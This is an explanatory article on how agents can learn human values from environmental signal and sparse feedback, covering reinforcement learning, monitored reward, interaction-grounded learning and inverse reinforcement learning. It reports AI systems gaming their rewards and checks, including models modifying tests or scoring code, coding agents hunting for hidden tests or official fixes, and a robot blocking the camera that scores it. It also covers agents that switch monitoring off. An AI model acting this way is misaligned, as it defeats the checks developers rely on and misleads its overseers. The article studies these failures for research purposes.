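# Learning human values from environmental signal and very little human feedback

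## What the problem is and the terms it needs

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies how a machine can come to pursue what people want when nobody has fully written that down. The problem is hardest for agents (systems that choose actions and respond to the results) that learn mostly by trial and error and get little feedback from people. For example, a household robot might take a million steps in its owner's flat, where a step is one small action such as rolling forward or closing a gripper, while the owner gives it only fifty yes-or-no answers, one for every 20,000 steps.

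A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so fifty answers carry at most fifty bits. Usually they carry less. If the owner says yes 95 per cent of the time and the robot expects this, each answer carries about 0.29 bits on average, and fifty answers carry about fourteen. A list that marks each of sixty objects in the flat as "may be moved" or "leave alone" has 2⁶⁰ possible versions, about a thousand times more than fifty answers can distinguish, and it covers only a small part of what the owner cares about. The robot can narrow the possibilities further only if something besides the answers makes some versions more likely than others.

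The owner's *intended values* are what the owner wants the robot to pursue and to leave alone, whether or not the owner has said so. *Sparse human feedback* means explicit answers, ratings, corrections or instructions that cover only a tiny fraction of the robot's experience. *Environmental signal* means anything else the robot observes as a result of acting, including measurements that engineers turn into reward.

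*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that acts and observes, and a user who can communicate intentions to it through a separate channel. The agent should end up behaving as the user intends. According to the paper, the environment alone does not determine what that behaviour is. For example, two owners with identical flats may want different things from identical robots. The paper also explains that the channel is narrow because learning a single Atari game by trial and error can take weeks of real-time play, and no person can comment on every move. It leaves aside whose preferences should count when several people disagree, as does the example of a robot with one owner.

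### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the standard method for training an agent, such as a robot, by trial and error. At each step the robot is in some *state*, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the robot stands, what its gripper holds, and what lies on the floor. The robot picks an *action*. The environment then makes a *transition* to a new state, which depends partly on chance. For example, a cup may slip. The robot also receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to each state or action.

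Training pushes the robot to maximise reward over time, and later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the *discounted return* from step t is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9. The robot can carry one cup to the sink at once for a reward of 1, or spend two steps fetching a tray and then deliver three cups together for a reward of 3:

One cup now: 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0 = 1
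Tray first: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.43

The tray is the better plan. With γ at 0.5, it would return only 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the single cup would be better. Whoever sets γ decides how much a delay matters, and so makes a small judgment about what the owner wants.

A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions. It gives each available action a probability in each state. A *value function* estimates the return the robot can expect from a state if it keeps following its policy. In the tray example, the value is 3 just before the robot delivers the cups, 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 one step earlier, and 2.43 at the start. Each value equals the next expected reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows. Many RL methods use this relation to learn from delayed results. After each step, the agent compares its old estimate with the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the new state,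 and moves the old estimate part of the way toward that sum. Actions that turn out better than expected become more probable.

"Value" in this technical sense means only predicted reward, so a robot's value function can be perfectly accurate and still reflect nothing its owner cares about.

### Reward, measurement and intended value

Suppose the owner wants the robot to tidy away the children's toys. An engineer fits a ceiling camera that counts the toys visible on the floor. The engineer then programs a reward of 1 each time the count falls by one, with no penalty when it rises. The count is the measurement, the programmed number is the reward, and the owner's wish is the intended value. Suppose also that there are ten toys on the floor at the start and that rewards are not discounted. The measurement, the reward and the intended value can differ in several ways.

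| What the robot does | Final count | Total reward | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the toys in their box | 0 | 10 | A tidy room |
| Pushes the toys under the sofa | 0 | 10 | A room that looks tidy |
| Puts the toys in the box, then tips them out and refills it five times | 0 | 60 | A tidy room, much later |
| Drops a cloth over the camera | 0 | 10 | Toys all over the floor |
| Leaves the toys because a child is coming straight back to the game | 10 | 0 | What the owner wanted |

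When the toys go under the sofa, the camera counts correctly, but the count is a poor measure of tidiness. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that usually tracks the intended value but doesn't always. With the refilled box, the final count and the state of the room are both right, but the formula rewards every fall in the count and ignores every rise. With the cloth, the count no longer depends on what is on the floor. An engineer could look for a better sensor, rewrite the formula or put the camera out of reach. None of these repairs helps with the child's game, because a count of toys contains no information about who is coming back to them.

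A value function can also drift from the intended value, because training fits it to reward. The forum post *What Values May an AI Learn?* considers a chatbot whose users rate it for being harmless, helpful and honest. An estimator of those ratings could learn to check each text against the chatbot's own beliefs, and so score honesty. But it would predict the ratings better by checking the text against the user's beliefs, since users mark down only the falsehoods they notice and sometimes mark down truths they wrongly reject. This is a thought experiment about an estimator that starts from nothing, and the post notes that current language models work differently because they start from human text. The gap between feedback and the intended value does not depend on starting from nothing, though. For example, if there is mess under the sofa where the owner cannot see it, the owner will still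 answer yes when the robot asks whether the room is tidy.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way the designers did not want. A well-known case is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite it along with a robot that tricked the model scoring it by placing itself between the camera and the object it had to grasp. They treat reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the sensors or memory that produce its reward, as a special case. Covering the camera with the cloth is an example of reward tampering.

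They also gave the first formal definition. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is not hackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

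The proxy that omits just the kitchen is safe only if the robot either always or never cleans each room. If the robot can randomise, one policy is to clean only the attic every time, and another is to always clean the kitchen and clean the attic nine times in ten. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 against 0.9) but lower on the true reward (1 against 1.9). Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, across all policies that may randomise, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank the policies identically or one gives every policy the same score.

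That standard is very strict, because a proxy fails it if improving on the proxy could ever do harm, however unlikely training is to find the harmful route. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than some base policy. In its traffic example, the true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time, and the base policy is typical human driving. What counts as reward hacking therefore depends heavily on the choice of base policy. If the base policy for the household robot were to stand still, hiding the toys under the sofa would be reward hacking only if the owner would rather have them on the floor, which seems too lenient for a robot bought to tidy up.

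*Goal misgeneralisation* means learning a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. It can happen even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it shared the world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe them.

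The agent still moved skilfully round obstacles, which matters because Shah and colleagues speak of goal misgeneralisation only if the agent remains capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits a different one. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of ability and not goal misgeneralisation. "Goal" here describes behaviour and implies no desire inside the machine. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a game-playing agent's skill at solving levels carried over to new ones, but its goal of collecting the coin did not. The paper also points out that a competent agent with the wrong goal can reach far worse states than one that stops working.

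An agent can also create the new situation itself. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster was always an improvement. Once it became skilled, the best policy was to hold back, but nothing in its experience had yet shown that. It usually cut down every tree and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to hold back. In runs where the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never recovered. As a household robot learns on the job, its growing skill similarly takes it into situations that its earlier experience did not cover.

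A handful of human examples can leave the same kind of gap. The researchers gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to request. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" All ten examples fit both the rule of asking for whatever is unknown and the rule of always asking something before answering.

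### Where information about values could come from

Five sources could supply some of what fifty answers leave out:

- People's behaviour is evidence, because an owner who always steps round a vase presumably wants it intact.
- The state of the home preserves traces of earlier choices, so that a vase still standing in a busy hallway after ten years suggests that people have taken care around it.
- Explicit answers include the fifty replies and also the scores, comparisons, demonstrations and stated objectives that Leike and colleagues list as ways for a user to communicate.
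- Concepts the robot has already learned, such as "fragile" or "belongs to a child", could let one answer settle thousands of cases.
- Measurements, such as the toy count or the owner's hours of sleep, can serve directly as reward, with all the risks of a proxy.

### Why the setting matters now

Developers now train language-model agents largely on rewards that a program computes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with the older practice of learning a reward from people's comparisons of responses. It calls training on automatically checked results "now the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agentic systems".

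Barber and Denain describe the procedure from accounts they gathered from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI. The model receives a task and a set of permitted actions, such as running code. A grader, typically automatic, scores each attempt, and training uses the scores to make successful strategies more likely. In a common coding task, the model has to repair a program until its tests pass. The tests are a proxy in the sense above, since one researcher they interviewed remarked that many solutions pass and that some are much better designed than others. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality in such tasks, even though models had become better at avoiding it over the previous year.

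The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise links the return of reward hacking to developers' growing use of RL for complex work such as software development. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates advanced models, recorded models raising their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code.

The behaviour persists in newer models. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding agents problems in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly every model still tried to find it, mostly on the hardest problems, by searching the project's history for the official fix or the file system for hidden tests. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. That would explain why they try it where it cannot work, but Gui tested finished models and did not observe their training.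 If Gui is right, this is reward hacking that continues after the reward for it is gone. It would not count as goal misgeneralisation, because the training reward itself was faulty.

Some researchers want to go much further in this direction. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect agents to learn "predominantly from experience", with a little human data supporting a lot of autonomous learning. Both have since started companies. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which is committed to reaching superintelligence through RL, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton has left the AI company Keen to build a system that learns in real time (Constantin, July 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

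## What interaction with an environment can and cannot reveal about values

Without these five sources, the household robot has only its own actions and their consequences to learn from. It can still learn a lot about the flat, such as how heavy a chair is, which door sticks, and what happens to a vase that falls. Whether it can learn anything about its owner's wishes depends on a short argument in probability theory and on how far that argument's premises hold in a real home.

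### An argument from Bayes' rule

Suppose the robot keeps a list of candidate reward functions, each a possible account of what its owner wants. It starts with a probability for each candidate, its *prior*. After some experience it computes revised probabilities, its *posterior*, with Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / Σ P(D | R′) P(R′)

D is the record of states and actions, R is one candidate, and the sum runs over every candidate R′ on the list. The *likelihood* P(D | R) is the probability of this record if R were correct. Candidates that make the record more likely gain probability from the others.

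The argument has three premises:

- The state in which the robot starts, and the transitions that follow its actions, do not depend on what the owner wants. A vase falls at the same speed whether or not anyone treasures it.
- The robot chooses its actions from what it has already observed, so the owner's wants cannot enter the record through the robot's choices.
- The robot has no prior belief that ties the way the world works to what the owner wants.

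Write hₜ for everything the robot has observed up to step t, and π for its policy. The likelihood is then

P(D | R) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | h₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | h₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

If the robot does not know the transition probabilities, it averages this product over the possibilities, and by the third premise the weights in that average are the same for every candidate. R appears nowhere on the right-hand side, so the likelihood is one number, L, for the whole list. L cancels:

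P(R | D) = L × P(R) / (L × Σ P(R′)) = P(R)

When an observation is equally likely under every hypothesis about a person's values, the posterior equals the prior. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to "the owner wants the vase left alone" and 0.3 to "the owner does not care about the vase". It nudges the vase, which topples. The chance of this was 0.9 under either hypothesis, so the probability of the first remains 0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.7.

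Under the three premises, more data does not help, because each step multiplies the odds between candidates by exactly 1 and so leaves them unchanged even after a million steps. If each step instead favoured one candidate by just one per cent, a thousand steps would multiply the odds in its favour by about 21,000.

A better learning algorithm does not help either. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) consider a learner whose only feedback is a copy of the situation it faced and the action it took. They point out that for any environment where an algorithm succeeds, one can construct another with the same observable statistics where that algorithm must fail.

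### Where the premises fail

In a real home the first premise is usually false, because the owner lives there. Suppose the robot believes that an owner who cares about the vase steps round it 95 per cent of the time, and that an indifferent owner does so 60 per cent of the time because the vase is slightly in the way. If the robot sees the owner step round the vase once, its probability that the owner cares rises from 0.7 to 0.79. After three independent observations it reaches 0.90. The robot learns from these observations only because the two percentages differ. If it believed that everyone steps round vases out of habit, the percentages would be equal and it would learn nothing.

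This inference assumes that the robot has a model of how wants produce behaviour, and that the model gives the observed behaviour different probabilities under different candidate wants. The robot cannot learn the whole model by watching the owner, because many combinations of wants and habits fit the same footsteps. This ambiguity is the central difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Learning from traces of past behaviour, such as a vase that has survived for years, requires a similar assumption about how care or neglect would have changed the scene.

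A reward channel can also provide evidence of what the owner wants, but only with an added assumption. The number on the toy counter on the ceiling is just another observation unless the robot assumes that the counter would have shown something different had the owner wanted something different. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the engineer who chose the reward has already made that assumption, which doesn't come from the data.

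*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) states the assumption as a separate rule that assigns reward functions to histories. In one of its examples, two parents each write down an answer, B or D, and the agent chooses which parent to consult before seeing both answers. The rule makes the chosen parent's answer decisive, so if the mother wrote B and the father wrote D, the agent should pursue B after choosing the mother and D after choosing the father. The agent sees the same two answers in both cases, so the answers alone do not determine the reward. Such a rule also gives the agent some control over its own goal, because an agent that could guess the answers in advance could consult whichever parent had set the easier task.

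The third premise fails when the robot already associates facts with values. If it believes that people tend to treasure fragile things, then learning that the vase is fragile raises the probability that the owner wants it left alone. The transitions then carry information about values, but only because something else, such as earlier training on human text, supplied the link. A robot that believed people keep fragile things only as clutter would draw the opposite conclusion from the same crash.

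### Paying to see the reward

Even if the robot can trust its reward channel, using it at every step may be impractical. If the rewards are the owner's judgments, each one takes up the owner's time. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that decides at every step whether to observe the reward. Every reward counts towards the agent's total, whether or not the agent observes it, but each observation subtracts a fixed amount c from that total.

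The simplest version is a *multi-armed bandit*, a repeated choice among a fixed set of actions with unknown average rewards. The agent tries to minimise its *regret*, the amount it loses over n rounds compared with blindly taking the best action every time:

Regretₙ = E[ Σ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ) ]

Here μ* is the average reward of the best action, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent looks at the reward and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot knows two ways to fold laundry, which please the owner 0.6 and 0.5 on average, and each look adds 0.2 to the regret. Folding the better way has an average regret of 0 without looking and 0.2 with looking. Folding the worse way and looking has an average regret of 0.3. Looking always increases regret in the current round, but the robot has to look to learn which way is better.

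Krueger and colleagues show that the agent's best plan is to ask all its questions first and then never ask again. The agent learns nothing from a round without a question and has one round fewer in which to use an answer, so if asking was not worthwhile in that round, it will not be worthwhile later.

The fee raises the regret from comparing nearly equal actions. In an ordinary bandit, such actions are hard to tell apart, but confusing them loses little reward per round. With the fee, each observation adds c to the regret, however small the difference between the actions. Worst-case regret over n rounds therefore grows in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

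An agent would also stop asking too early if it continued only when one more answer would change its decision, because a single answer rarely does. Krueger and colleagues propose estimating how many answers in a row it would take to change the decision, and asking only if the total points deducted for those answers would be less than some multiple of the expected loss from committing now. Suppose the multiple is 1, each answer deducts 2 points, and changing the decision would take about eight answers. The agent then keeps asking while it expects to lose more than 16 points by committing.

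In environments with many states, observing transitions is free but observing rewards costs money. The best agent sometimes explores first to learn how the world works, and only then pays to ask questions. Knowledge of the flat left the robot's posterior unchanged, but the robot can use it to work out which answers would affect a decision. If it must cross the hallway on every trip, it gains nothing by asking how the owner feels about it. Krueger and colleagues give the starting position in chess as an example of a state that no policy can avoid.

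One test used a ten-state environment shaped like a long letter Y, where only the two end states are worth asking about. Algorithms that estimated the value of each reward separately did best there because they did not query the states in the stem. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, algorithms that simulated whole querying strategies did better, and when the penalty for asking was high, an agent that never asked did remarkably well. The environments were tiny and the paper describes the work as preliminary, so the results support the reasoning about unavoidable states more than any particular algorithm.

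### When a monitor decides which rewards are visible

A reward may go unseen because of a fee, but also because the owner is out or the sensor covers only one room. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) introduced a model for such cases in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical form of the setting from the previous section. A *monitored* one adds a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. The environment produces a reward at every step, and the monitor shows the agent either this reward or a blank, written ⊥. The agent has to maximise the total of the environment's and the monitor's rewards, including those it never sees.

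*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of a button that switches monitoring on and off. With monitoring on, the agent sees its rewards but incurs a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the goal with monitoring off and collect the reward without seeing it. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the monitor has an "ask" action that immediately reveals the reward. The paper also distinguishes hidden rewards from sparse ones. An agent with sparse rewards sees a zero at most steps and so learns that those steps earn nothing, but a hidden reward could have any value.

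The model assumes a truthful monitor, which shows either the real reward or nothing. The toy counter with a cloth over it breaks this assumption. Monitored processes therefore cover missing rewards but not misleading ones.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) restates the definition of *indistinguishable* monitored processes. Two processes that differ only in their environment rewards are indistinguishable if every possible record, of any length, has the same probability in both. By Bayes' rule, the posterior equals the prior exactly when these probabilities are equal. If the true process M is indistinguishable only from itself, the agent can eventually identify it, and the problem is *solvable*. If even one reward never becomes visible, the problem is *unsolvable*. When no reward is ever visible, every policy is optimal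 under some reward function that fits the data, and researchers call the problem *hopeless*.

For unsolvable problems the agent needs a different standard of success. Let [M] be the set of all processes indistinguishable from M, and let M↓ be the member of that set in which every reward that can never be observed takes its lowest possible value, r_min. A policy is *minimax-optimal* if it is the best policy for M↓:

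V↓*(s) = max over π of V(s; π, M↓), for every state s

V(s; π, M↓) is the expected return from state s under policy π if M↓ is the true process. Lowering the hidden rewards can only lower a policy's return, so M↓ is the worst case for every policy, and the minimax-optimal policy is the one with the best guaranteed return. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with three paths. One leads to a snake, one to gold bars, and the third to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see the result of taking the third path. The minimax-optimal agent therefore takes the gold, even if the third path leads to the treasure.

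Monitored MBIE-EB builds a model of the world from counts of what it has observed. Agents of this kind usually explore optimistically, adding a bonus of β/√N to the estimated reward of an action they have seen rewarded N times, so that unfamiliar actions look attractive until the agent has tried them. But if an action's reward is hidden, N never grows and the agent keeps trying that action forever. The algorithm therefore assigns r_min to any action whose reward it has never seen. This alone would make the agent avoid actions whose rewards can be seen, but not easily.

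To fix this, the algorithm reserves some episodes only for exploration. In those episodes, the agent aims for actions whose reward it has not yet seen, and weights each by an upper bound on the probability of seeing its reward, given the failures so far. After n failures, that bound is 1 − e^(−β/n), where β here sets the level of confidence. With β at 3, the bound is 26 per cent after ten failures and 3 per cent after a hundred, so the agent gradually stops trying for rewards it keeps failing to see. In the experiments, the number of exploratory episodes grew only logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

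The main test environment had a treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and some states whose reward the agent could never see. A button switched on the monitor, which reduced the agent's reward by 0.2 for each step it was on. Kazemipour and colleagues also ran a version in which the monitor, even when on, showed the reward only 5 per cent of the time. Monitored MBIE-EB found the minimax-optimal policy in both versions. An earlier algorithm, Directed-E², kept entering the hidden states because it started with random estimates of their rewards and never got data to correct them. Across 48 benchmark tasks, Monitored MBIE-EB did better than Directed-E² on 43 and about equally well on five. When the researchers built in knowledge of how the 5 per cent monitor worked, it needed 30 per cent fewer steps.

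The hidden states in that environment were worth −10, the lowest possible value, so the pessimistic assumption happened to be true and lost the agent no reward. If they had been valuable, the same algorithm would have avoided them just as reliably. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that Directed-E² converges in unsolvable problems if it starts with pessimistic guesses. In both algorithms, then, the right behaviour in the hidden states comes from an assumption the designers supplied.

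They also proved that the guaranteed learning time grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward, and that no algorithm can avoid this factor. A reward that is visible one time in twenty can take twenty times as long to learn as one that is always visible.

### Learning from reactions whose meaning is unknown

A robot's owner may react to everything it does without ever rating it. The robot observes a face, a gesture or a tone of voice, but does not know which of them means approval. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) showed in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* that an agent can sometimes work this out from interaction alone. In each round, the agent sees a context x, takes an action a, and receives a feedback vector y, a list of numbers such as the pixels of an image. The feedback depends on a reward r of 1 or 0 that the agent never sees.

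The method requires feedback that carries some information about the reward, and it makes two further assumptions. The first is *conditional independence*, which means that once the reward is fixed, the feedback does not depend on the context or the action. For example, a robot's owner smiles the same way at every success, whatever the robot did. The second is that random behaviour mostly fails, which lets the robot tell which expression means success.

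To see how this works, suppose the owner wants one of ten objects and the robot has to guess which from the time of day and the room. It learns a policy π together with a *decoder* ψ, a function that turns feedback into an estimated reward between 0 and 1. It cannot simply maximise the decoded reward, because a decoder that calls every face a smile would score perfectly. Instead it maximises the difference between the decoded reward of its policy and that of random guessing. By conditional independence, this difference equals

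(V(π) − V(random)) × (ψ₁ − ψ₀)

V is the true success rate, and ψ₁ and ψ₀ are the decoder's average outputs after real successes and real failures. The product is large when a good policy is paired with a correct decoder. It is also positive when a bad policy is paired with an inverted decoder, because both factors are negative. With ten objects, random guessing succeeds a tenth of the time. A perfect policy with a correct decoder then scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, much higher than the (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1 scored by a policy that always fails with an inverted decoder. With only two objects, both pairs score 0.5, so the robot cannot tell whether it is doing what its owner wants or the opposite.

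The designer has to know that random actions usually fail, which is a small piece of information about values that the data do not contain. Researchers call this step *symmetry breaking*.

The algorithm starts with random actions, fits the policy and decoder together, acts on them, and occasionally returns to random actions. Xie, Langford and colleagues tested the approach on handwritten digits. The agent guessed which digit an image showed, then received an image of a handwritten 1 if the guess was right or a 0 if it was wrong. After 60,000 examples, it guessed correctly 82.2 per cent of the time. A comparable learner that saw the true reward reached 85.6 per cent, and one trained on the correct labels reached 90.6 per cent.

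Sorting the feedback images into groups would have solved that task too, but it does not work in general. Another example in the paper has ten possible worlds, and in each a different digit signals success while the other nine signal failure. If the learner guesses at random, every digit appears equally often in every world, so the feedback images alone look the same in all ten. The learner has to detect which images become more common when it changes its behaviour.

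The conditional independence assumption fails whenever the feedback also reflects the action. If the robot holds up a red cup, the owner's brain signals contain a response to red as well as approval or disapproval. In an example adapted from a 2022 paper by Xie and colleagues, the contexts and actions are the numbers 1 to 10, and an action succeeds if it equals the context. The feedback is the action's number, plus one if it succeeded, modulo 10. The perfect policy produces every feedback number equally often, as random guessing does, so it scores 0 with any decoder. A policy that always picks 1 fails nine times in ten, and each failure produces the feedback 1. Paired with a decoder that treats 1 as success, this policy scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

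The 2022 repair handles each action separately. Among the rounds in which the robot held up the red cup, the response to red is always present, so it cannot mislead the algorithm. Only the reward then links the context to the feedback. For each action, the algorithm trains one function to predict the reward from the context and another to decode it from the feedback. It trains the two to agree on real rounds and penalises agreement on shuffled ones, where the context and feedback come from different rounds. This recovers the reward except for its sign. To fix the sign, the algorithm applies each decoder to rounds from a baseline policy that the designer knows fails more than half the time with that action. If the decoder reports mostly successes, the algorithm flips it.

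On 271 classification datasets where the feedback included the action, the first method was right 15.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than always giving the same answer (25.3 per cent). The repaired method reached 35.7 per cent, and a learner that saw the true reward reached 58.0 per cent. The gap narrowed with more data, to 50.1 per cent against 58.4 per cent on 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples. Another experiment simulated brain scans of a person who thinks of one of three digits and then sees the machine's guess. The first method stayed at chance, about 33 per cent. The repaired method was right 89 per cent of the time with 1 per cent noise in the feedback and 64 per cent with 10 per cent noise.

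People also react differently to the same outcome, and *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) extended the guarantees to feedback that depends on the user or the situation. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended this to tasks with several steps, such as a conversation that the user judges at the end. Its decoder starts from random final actions and estimates which action came before each piece of feedback. Suppose one of five actions succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent. The chance that the robot took the good action is 0.9/1.3, or 69 per cent, after a success and 0.1/3.7, or 3 per cent, after a failure. Feedback that points strongly to a single action therefore signals success, again because the designer knows that most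 actions fail.

In a simulated task where the feedback was reversed for about three users in ten, the agent's average reward approached 0.7 after 40,000 episodes, and the best possible was 0.729. On two-turn dialogues for booking restaurants and films, it reached 0.95 out of 1. A language model wrote the wrong answers in those dialogues, which may have made them easier to reject than a real assistant's mistakes.

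In some final states every action has the same expected reward, for example when a chatbot can only reply that it does not know. Feedback in such a state cannot reveal how good or bad the state is, so the agent cannot tell whether to try to reach it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the designer has to supply the state's value, a constant c, because no amount of interaction could reveal it.

### What to do about values that stay hidden

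An agent in such a position can ask a person, assume that the unknown case resembles the known ones, or act cautiously. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) tried all three in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, using neural networks and a simulated robot that waters plants on a ten-by-ten grid. The robot earns 1 point for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

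In one experiment, a robot could ask to be monitored but lost 0.2 reward for each step of monitoring. A robot that learned a model of the reward asked at first and soon stopped, because the model could predict the rewards it no longer saw. A robot that treated every unseen reward as zero asked at every step. It saw no value in watering a plant unmonitored, so it kept accepting that loss to see rewards it would have earned anyway. How an agent treats missing rewards can therefore matter as much as how many rewards it sees.

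In the second experiment, the robot could not ask, and it saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. The problem is formally unsolvable, since nothing in the data rules out that the owner wants the plants on the right to stay dry. The network extended what it had learned on the left, and the robot watered plants about equally well on both sides. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the right half, where watering one lost the robot a point that it never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though they looked different in its input. The network extended what it had learned in both cases, and nothing in the data from the right half could have shown that this was correct for the plants and wrong for the cacti.

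To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models agree where they have seen plenty of data but often differ on unfamiliar plants. The most cautious robot repeatedly drew ten models and improved its policy against the most pessimistic of them. The ordinary robot watered one unfamiliar plant about four times per episode. The cautious robot gave that plant about a fifth as much water and gave familiar plants slightly more than the ordinary robot did. This method works only where the models disagree, so if all 500 wrongly favored watering a cactus, the cautious robot would still water it.

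Caution also works only when the robot has a safe option. Under the minimax rule, the robot avoids hidden rewards in favour of ones it has seen. But if every reward is hidden, including the reward for standing still, all behaviour is equally bad in the worst case and the rule can't choose between them. Even where the rule applies, the robot may have no safe option. Leaving an unfamiliar plant dry may kill it, and watering it may rot its roots. Which mistake is worse depends on what the owner wants, so someone has to tell the robot what that is or build in an assumption.

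## Inferring values from how people act

The owner of a household robot gives evidence of what they want all day, by stepping round a vase, shutting the nursery door or leaving the dishes until morning. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain such behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy. Economists do something similar when they infer preferences from purchases.

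Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem formally in 2000. Armstrong and Mindermann trace the methods that followed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Early algorithms looked for the reward function under which the person's policy outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin. In 2006, Nathan Ratliff and colleagues allowed for a person whose policy is somewhat worse than the best one. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues treated actions as random, with better ones exponentially more likely, and this approach has mostly replaced the older ones.

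### From footsteps to a reward function

Every IRL method needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their actions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three in most common use. Under *optimality*, the person always takes a best action. The *Boltzmann-rational* model allows for mistakes:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′))

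Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions. When β is 1, a person choosing between two actions picks the better one with a probability of 73 per cent if it is worth one point more, and 99.3 per cent if it is worth five points more. A larger β means the person chooses the best action more reliably.

The *maximum causal entropy* model supposes that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability:

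E[ Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ))) ]

H is entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and α sets the size of the bonus. "Causal" means that each choice can depend only on what has happened so far. Nobody needs to believe that people enjoy randomness. The bonus is a way of choosing, among the policies that fit the observed behaviour, the one that assumes the least beyond it. Three equations give the best policy under this objective:

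Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]
V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α)
π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α)

The last line is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/α, except that Q accounts for randomness in the person's later choices, whereas Q* assumes those choices will be perfect.

To fit the model, the engineer writes the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable facts about a step, such as whether it brushes the vase:

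R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

The algorithm then looks for the weights θ that make the observed actions most probable. It climbs the log-likelihood, the sum of log π(a | s) over everything the owner did. The slope of this sum in the direction of one weight is

observed total of feature i − expected total of feature i

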